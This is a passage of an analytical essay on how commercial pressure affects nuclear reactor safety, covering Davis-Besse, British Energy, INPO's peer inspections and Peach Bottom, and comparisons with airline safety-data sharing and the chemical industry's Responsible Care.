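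If the inspector general was right, commercial pressure affected the regulator as well as the company. That would weaken Hausman's argument, which relies on owners expecting the regulator to close an unsafe plant. Owners have less reason to fear a shutdown if they know the regulator hesitates to order one because of the cost.

### Why the threat of a shutdown failed

The argument that a valuable plant protects itself assumes that its owner weighs the cost of a shutdown. An owner who thinks only of money will put off a job if

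cost of the job > perceived chance that delay leads to a shutdown × cost of the shutdown

Suppose that cleaning and inspecting the lid properly would have cost FirstEnergy $1m. Delaying the work made financial sense only if the chance of a $600m shutdown was below 1 in 600. The managers either thought that the chance was tiny or never weighed it. A larger penalty would have done little to change their minds, because penalties deter only people who see the danger.

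At Northeast Utilities the danger was easier to see, but the people making the decision would not bear most of the loss. If a manager stands to lose 1% as much as the shareholders, a $600m shutdown would cost the manager $6m. A different remedy would be needed there, such as tying executives' pay to safety or having a board that asks harder questions.

The argument that owners will protect valuable plants therefore also depends on managers recognising the risk and sharing in the loss. It has some force, because both companies' plants were still worth repairing and other owners could learn from what the shutdowns had cost.

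These two cases also became famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how often cost-cutting ends this way. The median cost of nuclear electricity fell from 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1987 to 1.9 cents in 1996, according to a Westinghouse executive, while emergency shutdowns and other safety indicators improved across the industry. Most owners evidently cut costs without the problems seen at Northeast Utilities.

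Neither case tests the effect of selling a plant into a competitive market. Northeast Utilities was a regulated utility preparing for competition, and Davis-Besse still belonged to the group that included the utilities that had built it. The economists Wolak and Taylor argue that restructuring the electricity industry created new conflicts between public safety and an owner's finances. But regulation also creates such conflicts, because a utility's prices usually stay fixed between reviews by the state commission and it can keep what it saves in the meantime.

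### Lessons from Britain's privatised reactors

In 2001, a few months before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, the NRC published *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a study of how competition might affect nuclear safety. Bier, Joosten and colleagues (2001) looked for lessons in American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power. They drew on interviews with managers, unions and regulators, and on more than 250 documents, by Meiller's (2001) count in *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape*. They did no statistical analysis of their own. They were asked to list possible dangers, so the study is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

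Britain's newer reactors passed from the state to a private company, British Energy, in 1996. Bier and colleagues found neither the delayed maintenance nor the hurried restarts they had expected. Managers told staff to finish repairs properly even if the reactor restarted late, because an unplanned stop when prices were high would cost more than the delay. Station staff also worked far from head office and lived close to the reactors with their families.

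The problems were in the engineering departments. British Energy cut its staff by about a quarter over several years, assuming that the workload would shrink. In 1999 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the British safety regulator, audited the results. The company's own rules let people leave only once certain conditions were met, such as having a trained replacement. The NII found that managers had sometimes accepted a promise to provide training instead, and had let people go before the training was provided. Some areas of expertise depended on a single employee, and others on contractors alone. Staff in Scotland were working long overtime and under-reporting it.

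The NII judged staffing in the English part of British Energy "just sufficient". It told the company to stop cutting staff until it could show that its workload forecasts were reliable.

British Energy explained that privatisation had created extra work and that safety reviews of its older reactors had taken more effort than planned. By then, many employees had agreed to leave and found other jobs. The company thought it would be wrong to go back on those agreements, so it hired contractors to fill the gaps. It also pointed out that staffing at the power stations had hardly changed. This account of honest misjudgement is plausible, but the company still ended up short of experts.

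British Energy's privatised plants were very profitable when it made these cuts, partly because of subsidies paid for by a levy on fossil-fuel electricity. Bier and colleagues suggest that the cuts might have gone deeper without the subsidies, but their main evidence of harm comes from a company that was not short of money.

The difference between equipment and people also matters when interpreting Hausman's results. A worn pump soon costs its owner sales, but when an engineer leaves, the plant loses knowledge it may not need for years. Counts of unplanned shutdowns would therefore soon reflect worn pumps but could miss a slow loss of expertise.

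### What the regulator should watch

Bier and colleagues thought the transition itself was dangerous, because companies were reorganising faster than managers or regulators could check the effects. They suggested that the NRC might treat an owner's financial difficulty as an early sign of declining safety, because weak finances had been associated with more accidents at airlines and railroads.

The effect of staff cuts on safety was harder to judge. American railroads halved their workforce after deregulation while their track became safer, but investigators of several later railroad accidents named understaffing and fatigue as contributing factors. American nuclear companies also cut staff. One former executive described reducing the total workforce at the Diablo Canyon plant in California by about half, and many of those cut were contractors. When his company offered to move about 40 employees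 there from the San Francisco area, only about five accepted, so offering transfers did not guarantee keeping experts.

Mergers caused some of the clearest problems. The worst followed the merger of the Union Pacific and Southern Pacific railroads in the 1990s. Bier and colleagues link such problems to poor planning, understaffing and bad labour relations. They also saw a possible benefit of mergers for nuclear power, because a company with many reactors could move its own specialists between plants and rely less on contractors. FirstEnergy was formed by a merger in 1997, although the corrosion at Davis-Besse probably had older causes too.

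British and American regulators responded differently. The NII added Licence Condition 36 to every reactor's licence, requiring owners to analyse the safety effects of a major reorganisation or staff cut before making it. It also recruited two more inspectors for the extra work. American owners already had to check the safety effects of changing equipment, but the NRC had no matching rule for staffing changes. The NRC's own staff also fell, from more than 3,300 in 1993 to about 2,800 in 2000.

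The NRC expected its performance indicators or routine inspections to reveal a poor attitude to safety. Its own advisory committee doubted this, according to the report for the NRC. The committee soon turned out to be right, when the indicators at Davis-Besse gave no warning of the corrosion there.

By 2004 the NRC had tightened its financial checks. Its *Fact Sheet on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation* says that owners whose prices are no longer regulated must meet extra financial standards and give further assurance that they can pay to dismantle their plants. These checks might identify an owner that is running out of money, but they would probably have missed Northeast Utilities, whose profits were rising.

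### Paying plants for output

State regulators had already tried rewarding utilities for running their reactors more. Saltzman (1984), in *Incentive Regulation by State PUCs*, counted such plans in eleven states. A typical plan set a target for the plant's output and let the utility keep some of the gain if the plant exceeded it, or made the utility pay some of the cost of replacement power if the plant fell short.

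The NRC kept surveying these plans from 1989 because it worried about their effect on safety. The NRC's *Incentive regulation of investor-owned nuclear power plants by public utility regulators* states that the plans could make plants less safe. For example, Graniere, Duann and Hegazy (1993) warn that a utility rewarded for keeping its plant available may put off scheduled maintenance. The same reward could also lead another utility to prevent faults.

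The form of the reward can matter as much as its size. In a hypothetical plan, a utility earns $5m if its reactor produces at least 75% of its maximum output over the year. In mid-December the reactor is on course for 75.3%, and an operator wants to stop it for two days to investigate a leak. Two days are 0.55% of a year, so stopping would lower the total to about 74.75%, and the utility would lose the whole $5m. A reactor on course for 85% or 60% could stop for two days without affecting the reward. A plan that paid a small amount for every extra megawatt-hour would avoid this sudden loss.

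Madsen found a similar pattern at airlines close to their profit targets. But the warnings about output plans are based on reasoning about incentives and do not show that reactors under such plans had more accidents or near misses.

### Plants awaiting closure and plants on subsidies

Invented numbers illustrate Hausman's warning about plants close to shutting down. Suppose a new component costs $12m and prevents $2m of losses a year. If the plant runs for another 20 years, the component saves $40m and pays for itself. If the plant closes in four years, it saves only $8m and does not. Bier and colleagues expected competition to make some plants close earlier, and so to bring forward this period of weak incentives to invest. They had theory to support this but no measured decline in safety.

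The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts is a later and more direct example. Entergy, a power company, bought it in 1999, making it one of the first merchant plants. In September 2015, after repeated equipment problems, the NRC put Pilgrim in the lowest performance category in which a reactor may keep running. A month later Entergy announced that it would close the plant by mid-2019, blaming low electricity prices and rising costs. The NRC increased its inspections, and in March 2019, less than three months before the plant closed, it decided that Entergy had made the improvements the agency wanted.

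The poor performance came before the announcement, so the decision to close cannot have caused it, though Entergy may already have been holding back spending on a plant with poor prospects. Safety then improved even though the owner had few future profits to protect, which suggests that close inspection can make up for weak incentives. This evidence comes from only one plant, which the NRC was watching unusually closely.

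Subsidies should help safety by giving an owner more future profits to lose, as long as the owner expects the money to last. British Energy lost its early protection, and by September 2002, after wholesale electricity prices had fallen, it needed emergency government loans to keep operating. The rescue also showed other owners that a government may be unwilling to let a nuclear company fail, which could make them less afraid of bankruptcy.

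In 2019 Ohio passed a law charging electricity customers about $150m a year to keep Davis-Besse and another nuclear plant open, after the FirstEnergy subsidiary that owned them had gone bankrupt. FirstEnergy later admitted to bribing state officials to get the law passed, and Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021 before the plants had received any money. The plants kept running without the subsidies. Hausman's data ended before these subsidies were introduced, so her results cannot show whether state support makes a struggling plant safer.

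The conditions attached to a subsidy could also affect safety. The Manhattan Institute's *Is There a Future for Nuclear Power in the United States?* proposes tying support to electricity prices and requiring plants to become more efficient over time. Linking payments to prices would help owners most when they were under the most financial pressure. An efficiency target could bring back the problem with the older output plans, especially if a plant that just missed it lost the whole payment.

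## How do American nuclear operators police one another?

Northeast Utilities and FirstEnergy both neglected their reactors while they were members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 to prevent such neglect. INPO sends teams of nuclear staff to inspect its members' plants, grades each plant and shows the grades to all the members' chief executives. American reactors have become far more reliable since 1979, and INPO probably deserves some of the credit. Nobody can say how much, because every owner joined within about a year and the NRC tightened its rules over the same period. INPO depends on the NRC's power to close a plant. It found serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania more than two years before the NRC ordered the plant to close, but the company replaced its leaders only after that order.

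### Why the utilities agreed

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident wanted stricter federal standards, but in its first recommendation it urged the industry to set and police its own. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident. According to David and colleagues, every utility running or building a reactor had joined by the end of 1980.

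*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the main account of how this happened. Officials told Rees that each utility had been an "island unto itself" until the accident convinced them that the worst-run plant in the country could ruin everyone else. Rees's interviews, well over a hundred of them, are good evidence of why utilities joined INPO, but weaker evidence of how well it worked, because insiders tend to think well of what they have built.

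The owners had good reason for their fear. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) puts the cost of clean-up, liability and lawsuits at over $4bn. General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, had to arrange $412m of credit to buy replacement power, and state regulators did not let it earn a return on the undamaged reactor until that reactor restarted in 1985. Other owners had done nothing wrong, but the NRC required them to retrain operators and refit control rooms, and utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders. Rust and Rothwell estimate that tougher regulation after the accident wiped out over 90% of the profits owners could expect from their existing reactors. This estimate is rough because it comes from a model that assumes owners maximise profits, but even a much smaller loss would have given them a strong reason to prevent another accident.

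### How an inspection works

INPO is a non-profit body whose directors are mostly chief executives of its members. Each utility pays according to the number of reactors it owns. In 2010 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It put INPO's budget that year at $99m, a little under $1m for each of the 104 reactors then running. INPO had about 400 staff, some 60 of them on long-term loan from members. It matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies often cannot, so it can hire people who know the work as well as those they inspect.

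The NRC's rules set out what an owner must do to keep its licence, and INPO's standards go further. INPO writes performance objectives and descriptions of good practice instead of checklists, so that plants will not treat safety as box-ticking.

About 20 people inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peer evaluators who join for that inspection only. Peer evaluators may not work for the company under inspection. Inspectors from member companies also take what they learn back to their own plants.

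An inspection takes five or six weeks. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and then two weeks on site examining operations, maintenance and engineering and watching the operators handle emergencies on a simulator. If possible, it also watches a real start-up or shutdown. It looks at how well the staff find and correct their own mistakes, which is hard to judge from performance figures. The team then writes its report, which can take a week or two because INPO's president reviews it. The plant replies with the steps it plans to take, and INPO follows up on the weaker plants or arranges for other members to help.

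Each site receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. The shares in the table are from around 2010.

| Grade | Share of sites | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | INPO congratulates the plant at an industry dinner |
| 2 | 40% to 50% | Other chief executives see the grade |
| 3 | 10% to 15%, together with grade 4 | The chief executive usually describes the remedy to the others |
| 4 | See grade 3 | The chief executive must explain the problems to the others on the spot |
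| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant should shut down |

INPO's president reveals the grades once a year, usually in November, in a private conference session with only the utilities' chief executives, of whom there were 26 in 2010. They understand the business too well to accept a weak excuse, and each has money at risk in the others' plants. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant and knew less about its coal plants. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said.

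### Shared reports and training

INPO posts useful lessons from its inspections on a private website for members, after removing the name of the plant involved. Anonymity makes it easier for a plant to admit a mistake. INPO also exchanges operating data with the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which does similar work internationally.

INPO accredits each utility's training programmes, usually every two years. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) quotes a former NRC official who says the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO. Utilities expanded training after Three Mile Island, where operators had misread what the reactor was doing. American utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The number of training staff rose eightfold in ten years, while the number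 of reactors rose by two-thirds. The NRC was also pressing for more training, so INPO was not solely responsible for the growth.

INPO and the NRC meet four times a year to discuss trends. INPO keeps the grades to itself, but it tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant.

### Insurance and shared liability

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) also charges plants with better grades lower premiums. NEIL is a mutual insurer that the plant owners control, and it covers damage to the plant, decontamination and the cost of lost power. Its staff may read the grades at INPO's office at least once a year but may not take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility has ever left, and the Deepwater Horizon commission expected that NEIL's board would soon consider withdrawing cover from one that did.

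The threat of losing cover is probably a stronger incentive than the difference in premiums. NEIL's discounts are not public, but another insurer's premiums give an idea of the scale. In 1987 American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public, charged about $800,000 a year for a typical reactor and could lower this by 20% or raise it by 30% depending on the plant's safety record. The difference between the best and worst records was therefore about $400,000 a year, which the reactor in the earlier example earned in about seven hours.

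The Price-Anderson Act, which limits what an owner owes the public after an accident, also makes every owner share in the bill. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes the two layers of cover in place at the time. Commercial insurance paid the first $160m, and then every reactor in the country owed up to $5m, whoever had the accident. With about 100 reactors, this added $500m. The owner of the reactor that had the accident and its suppliers owed nothing beyond the total of $660m. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Study*, Congress raised the limit to $7bn in 1988, or between $60m and $70m a reactor.

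Because the payment is the same for everyone, it gives an owner little reason to improve its own plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required new emergency displays and procedures but set no deadline. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how long a utility would wait to adopt them, assuming that they cut each reactor's annual chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. With a shared payment of $5m, the utility would wait 3.81 years. Raising the payment to $65m cut the wait only to 3.58 years. But if utilities that had adopted the changes owed 30% less, the wait fell to 1.65 years.

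A rough calculation with the same figures shows why. The expected payment for each reactor is

100 reactors × 0.03% × $65m = $1.95m a year

| Change | Annual saving to the owner on the expected payment |
|---|---|
| The owner installs the system | About $2,000 |
| The other 99 reactors install it | About $193,000 |
| The owner installs it and owes 30% less | About $587,000 |

If we count only this payment, an owner gains about a hundred times as much from care taken at all the other reactors as from care at its own, though an accident at its own plant would cost it far more in other ways. This gives the owners a financial reason to inspect one another, and INPO provides the means. NEIL's premiums work more like Dubin and Rothwell's discount, because they reward an owner for its own record.

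### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. A year later INPO found that the plant had got worse. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman, J. Lee Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", according to the group's *Peach Bottom chronology*. The company seems to have been preoccupied with building and starting up another plant, Limerick.

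The NRC also knew that something was wrong. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of errors by licensed operators. NRC staff found complacency among them, and the agency's senior official wrote to tell Everett.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on shift, playing video games and having rubber-band fights. The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. But Victor Stello, the NRC's senior official, told its commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) that the agency had acted after confirming information early in its own investigation. His account dates from closer to the event, and INPO had already been reporting problems for 27 months without any such order.

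The company was slow to change even then. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that in September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave its executives what his spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from Zech. In October INPO returned and found that the company had done little to hold its senior managers to account.

INPO then took its case to the board of directors, meeting members of a special committee in Atlanta in December 1987. A few weeks later it sent the committee's chairman a confidential letter, now in the NRC's public files, about serious problems at the plant and in the company's head office. It also convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the company's plan to restart the reactors as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs. Everett conceded, in an open letter to employees printed in the Philadelphia Electric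 Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, that a company's culture has to change from the top.

The NRC's staff considered INPO's concerns alongside their own when they reviewed the plan, and the commissioners voted in 1989 to let the plant restart. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250m, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That included its share of a $1.25m fine, the largest the agency had imposed until then.

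INPO's early warnings failed because they went to the people who were causing the problem. It works mainly by embarrassing chief executives, and it has no legal power to close a plant if they ignore it. It wrote to the chairman in January 1986 but did not talk with the board's committee until nine months into the shutdown. By then the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart, so it could hardly ignore a hostile report from the rest of the industry. Other utilities concluded that INPO had "a great deal of clout", but much of that clout came from the NRC's order.

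The case also shows that inspectors can find problems that statistics miss. In David and colleagues' figures for 1980–85, one Peach Bottom reactor had a slightly lower risk of unplanned outages than the average plant in their sample, and the other had a slightly higher risk. A regulator who watched only those figures would have had no reason to worry about the plant, but INPO's inspectors had already found it in decline.

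### Did INPO make reactors safer?

The industry's record improved greatly after 1979.

| Measure | Before or soon after the accident | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic scrams per plant | 7.4 in 1980 | 1.6 in 1990 |
| Share of the time that reactors ran | About 60% in 1980 | Above 90% in 2008–10 |
| Risk of an unplanned outage while running (1976–79 = 100) | 80 in 1980–85 | 51 in 1986–91 |

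Rust and Rothwell quote the scram figures from the National Research Council, Claims Journal reports the running time, and David and colleagues estimated the outage risks. Workers are also safer. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011) finds that the average radiation dose among workers who received any had fallen by more than 90% since the accident.

The United States has also had no reactor meltdown since Three Mile Island, but this is only weak evidence that reactors became safer. In the mid-1980s the NRC put the chance of a meltdown at about 0.03% per reactor per year. If that estimate was right and the risk had stayed the same, 100 reactors would have had about a 30% chance of operating for the next 40 years without a meltdown.

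The study by David and colleagues gives the best evidence on unplanned outages. A simple count per year would flatter the industry, because reactors spent more time out of service after the accident. The researchers therefore studied 5,349 periods of continuous running at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991, with a model of the form

risk of an unplanned outage on day t = baseline for day t × exp(a + other terms)

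Here a has a separate value for each plant before the accident, during the reforms (1980–85) and afterwards. The other terms allow for how recently the plant refuelled, how long its last stop was and whether it was new. The change in a shows how much a plant improved, after allowing for these differences.

The average risk fell by 20% during the reforms and by nearly half overall. Most of the improvement came at plants with poor records. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved by more than chance would explain, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest risk.

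Two features of these results suggest that the reforms mattered. Plants usually improve quickly when they are new and then more slowly, but these improved faster in their second decade, after new training and equipment had arrived. The worst plants, where inspectors would have concentrated, also gained the most. David and colleagues rejected the explanation that the worst plants had simply been unlucky before and then returned to normal, because the plants with the best records did not get worse in the same way. They also doubted that the results improved because operators had become more willing to keep reactors running despite problems, since American reactors shut down automatically when readings go beyond set limits.

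Reactors run by the same utility at the same site had similar records in ten of eleven cases. Reactors of similar age and design often had very different records when different companies ran them. This supports INPO's view that management matters, although reactors at the same site usually share a design and a builder too.

But the study does not separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Both made reducing scrams an explicit goal, began new monitoring within about a year of the accident, and would have given the worst plants the most attention. In the later 1980s the NRC also closed several plants for years, which gave every other owner a strong reason to improve.

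Rust and Rothwell found that forced outages became rarer after the accident but lasted longer, so reactors spent a larger share of their time in them. Owners may have been making more thorough repairs, or the NRC may have been slower to let them restart. State regulators had also become less willing to let utilities pass higher costs on to customers, which gave utilities a financial reason to prevent breakdowns. And utilities lengthened the time between refuellings from 12 months to 18, which lets a reactor run more without making it any safer.

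### The MIT study

Camacho writes that 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That research is almost certainly *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), a master's thesis in nuclear engineering and technology policy. Khan built a computer simulation of how information flows between INPO and its members, and linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. The combined model was meant to represent how much a utility learns through INPO.

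A simulation of this kind can show how INPO might improve a plant's performance and how the effects would build up, but not that INPO did so, because the modeller decides in advance how much a utility learns from each shared report. If the model assumes that members learn from one another, its plants will tend to do better with INPO than without it. A proper test would compare INPO's members with real plants that did not belong to it, but there were none.

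### Evidence on the regulator

*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) provides some separate evidence about government scrutiny. Benson compared reactors by how long regulators took to grant their operating licences. After allowing for technical features, age, and economic and political conditions, he found that a 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer reported safety events each month. Reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before a 1971 court ruling and 46 months for those under review when the court ruled. By his estimate, a difference of that size would be associated with about 27% fewer events.

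Benson says his data cannot establish cause and effect. A long review may have led an owner to correct design faults, but an owner who faced determined local opponents might have been more careful anyway. Still, plants that faced longer reviews did better even though INPO inspects all plants on much the same schedule, which suggests that INPO cannot explain everything.

Every reactor belonged to INPO, so its effect can't be measured by comparing members with non-members, as Hausman compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept. Operators were also gaining experience and getting new instruments in the same years. The plant sales may explain part of the later rise in running time, but they came too late to explain the fall in scrams during the 1980s. INPO and the NRC are the most likely causes of that fall, though the evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

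If researchers knew which plants had received a grade of 3 or 4 from INPO, and when, they could see whether those plants improved faster than others with similar records. Closer attention from the NRC would still confound the result, but much less than it does now.

### Secret grades and paying members

INPO keeps the grades secret so that plants will be frank with inspectors. If a bad grade could frighten investors or supply evidence in a lawsuit, managers would have more reason to hide problems. But secrecy also prevents a plant's neighbours from learning that the industry rates it poorly. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, only chief executives and site managers receive the results. A company's other directors can replace its chief executive, but they may not know about a bad grade that would justify doing so. Outside researchers also see little. The Stoneturn team, working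 for a federal commission, could not arrange a meeting with INPO in the two months it had.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it, and has sometimes faulted both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting plants rigorously enough. INPO's members choose its directors from their own ranks and approve its budget. Many of its inspectors will return to companies whose plants their colleagues will inspect, so both sides might find it convenient to be lenient. The arrangement works only if chief executives fear an accident at another company more than a bad grade for their own plants. They have reason to, because the owners share losses from an accident. The industry did act against a member over Peach Bottom, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.

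INPO has also failed to prevent serious lapses. It was inspecting plants while acid was eating into the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, and during the decade of cost-cutting at Millstone. Millstone's problems did not show up in its outage figures either. David and colleagues found that the risk of an unplanned outage at its two older reactors more than halved between the late 1970s and 1986–91, when the cost-cutting was already under way. Neither case proves that INPO does little good, because nobody counts the failures it has prevented.

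Another criticism is that the NRC leaves too much to the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The issue has returned with plans for fewer plant inspections, which the NRC's present chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

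Nieh may be right about the inspections. INPO's inspectors noticed the decline at Peach Bottom early, but they could not make the company act on what they found. If the NRC inspects less because it trusts INPO, it may be slower to use the powers INPO needed at Peach Bottom.

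## Does policing by peers survive when the members compete?

The utilities that founded INPO were regional monopolies, so one in Ohio could teach another in Georgia what it knew about running reactors without losing customers. Around 2000, about half of the country's reactors began to sell power at market prices, which gave their owners a reason to share less. Every utility with an American nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but its secrecy makes it hard to tell whether members are as frank as they were. Airlines compete much harder than reactor owners and still share safety data. In the chemical industry, companies that joined a scheme called Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out.

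### INPO after the plant sales

When a reactor stops, the grid replaces it with costlier plants, the market price rises a little, and every other owner selling in that market earns more. An owner who helps a rival avoid stoppages gives up that extra income. Leaving aside staff time, helping pays only if

fall in the rival's accident risk × the owner's loss if the rival has an accident > income given up

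In an invented example, an owner has five 1,000-megawatt reactors, and the price of power rises by 50 cents per megawatt-hour whenever a rival's reactor is down. Each such day earns the owner an extra 5,000 × 24 × $0.50 = $60,000, so advice that prevents two days of stoppages a year costs it $120,000 a year. Suppose an accident at the rival's plant would cost this owner $5bn, because the public and the NRC would turn against every reactor. If the advice cuts the rival's accident risk from 0.03% to 0.027% a year, it is worth $150,000 a year to the owner, which leaves a net gain of only $30,000. An owner in another region would lose no revenue by helping, because the rival's stoppages would not raise the price it receives.

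INPO's members were still lending inspectors and comparing grades when the Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO in 2010, about a decade after most of the plant sales. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* gives an example of informal help. A reactor operator at Entergy's River Bend plant in Louisiana contacted Ed McVey, an Exelon manager, after the two met on an industry committee. McVey spent a week at the plant with his managers' approval, and River Bend put his suggestions into practice over the next year. The article calls the companies competitors, but Exelon's reactors were in Illinois and the mid-Atlantic states, so Exelon probably gave up little more than McVey's time.

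Executives say the pressure from peers is real. Jim von Suskil of NRG Energy, a company that sold power at market prices, told Claims Journal in 2010 that chief executives are "really challenged by their peers" about poor results. Michael Morris of American Electric Power said the industry knows "we sink or swim together". INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that members' costs fall when they work together, and that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10m. That is roughly a week's revenue for the reactor in the earlier example, so a merchant owner has a financial reason to want INPO's advice. All three speakers have an interest in INPO's reputation, and none offered a comparison with the years before the sales.

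The regulator's statements don't settle the matter either. An NRC fact sheet says the agency must ensure that economic pressure does not reduce safety margins, but this describes its duty and is not evidence that it succeeded. A 2001 study for the NRC by Bier and colleagues listed comparisons with other companies among the activities that owners might cut under competition. It also reported concerns that American railroads had under-reported safety problems since deregulation. In some interviews, companies were reluctant to tell the researchers about equipment failures and staff performance. But the study came too soon after the sales to show what reactor owners went on to do.

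Anyone with access to INPO's records could test whether its reviews became less frank by checking whether a bad grade predicted later trouble at a plant as well after 2000 as before. If inspectors had become more lenient toward companies that might one day employ them, or members had begun to hide more, the grades would have predicted trouble less well.

A company with 15 or 20 reactors can learn from its own plants, so it gains less from outsiders than a utility with one reactor does and might come to treat INPO's visits as a formality. There seems to be no public evidence on whether this has happened. Such a company can add its own inspections, but it can't easily drop INPO's because the owners' mutual insurer expects members to stay in INPO.

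### How competing airlines share safety data

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew, who had not received the warning, made the same mistake on the same approach and hit high ground, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA then set up a national system for reporting near misses, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power over pilots. Later programmes also rely on people reporting more when their reports cannot easily be used against them.

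| Programme | What it collects | Who sees it | What protects the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | Reports from pilots, controllers and others | NASA's analysts, who remove names before releasing anything | The FAA waives fines and suspensions for most accidental violations reported within ten days |
| Aviation Safety Action Programs (1990s) | Reports from an airline's employees | A committee of the airline, the FAA and usually the union | The FAA forgoes legal penalties, except for crimes, drug or alcohol use and deliberate breaches |
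| Flight Operational Quality Assurance (1990s) | Recorder data from routine flights | The airline; the FAA sees combined figures without names | An FAA rule bars its use for penalties, except for crimes and deliberate acts |
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, or ASIAS (2007) | Data from the two airline programmes above, combined with FAA data such as radar tracks | Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit company; each airline can compare itself with the industry | A joint board of the FAA and industry approves studies, and members agree not to use the data for punishment |

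ASIAS can show an airline that its crews make unstable approaches at a certain airport more often than the industry average, without revealing which rivals do better. That protects commercial secrets and removes the temptation to advertise a competitor's bad record, but passengers can't use the data to choose a safer airline.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) decides what to do with such information. The FAA and the industry founded it in 1997, after the ValuJet fire and other crashes, and chair it jointly. Airlines, manufacturers and unions take part. Its analysts study accidents, and now also patterns in ASIAS, and list measures that might have prevented the accidents. They score each measure by how much risk it would remove and what it would cost. Members then agree to adopt some of the measures, usually without waiting for a regulation.

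CAST set out to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80% in ten years. The FAA reports that the risk fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits CAST's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. A fall of that size is plausible, since large airlines had about 80% fewer fatal accidents per flight hour in 2001–17 than in 1983–2000. CAST's share of the fall is unknown, because nearly every airline benefited from its measures and the FAA made some of them compulsory, such as equipment that warns crews of high ground ahead. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, call industry consortia "key to improving safety outcomes" in both aviation and nuclear power, but the official documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories they draw on can't separate the consortia's work from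 everything else that changed.

Sharing can break down, though the best-known lapse had little to do with competition. American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots stopped in 2008 because the company and the union disagreed about discipline. Collecting data also does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. After the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington, the NTSB searched records the FAA already held for roughly the previous three years and counted 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come close to each other near the airport.

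Airlines give up little by taking part. They rarely compete on safety, so a rival that learns from their mistakes doesn't take their customers. A rival's crash can also reduce their bookings, as the study from Taiwan found. Most importantly, they only have to share information and choose among measures they helped to design. A scheme that made members spend heavily against their own interest would be a harder test of peer policing.

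### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours. They required companies to run certain kinds of programme but did not specify how far to cut emissions.

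Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside checked it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

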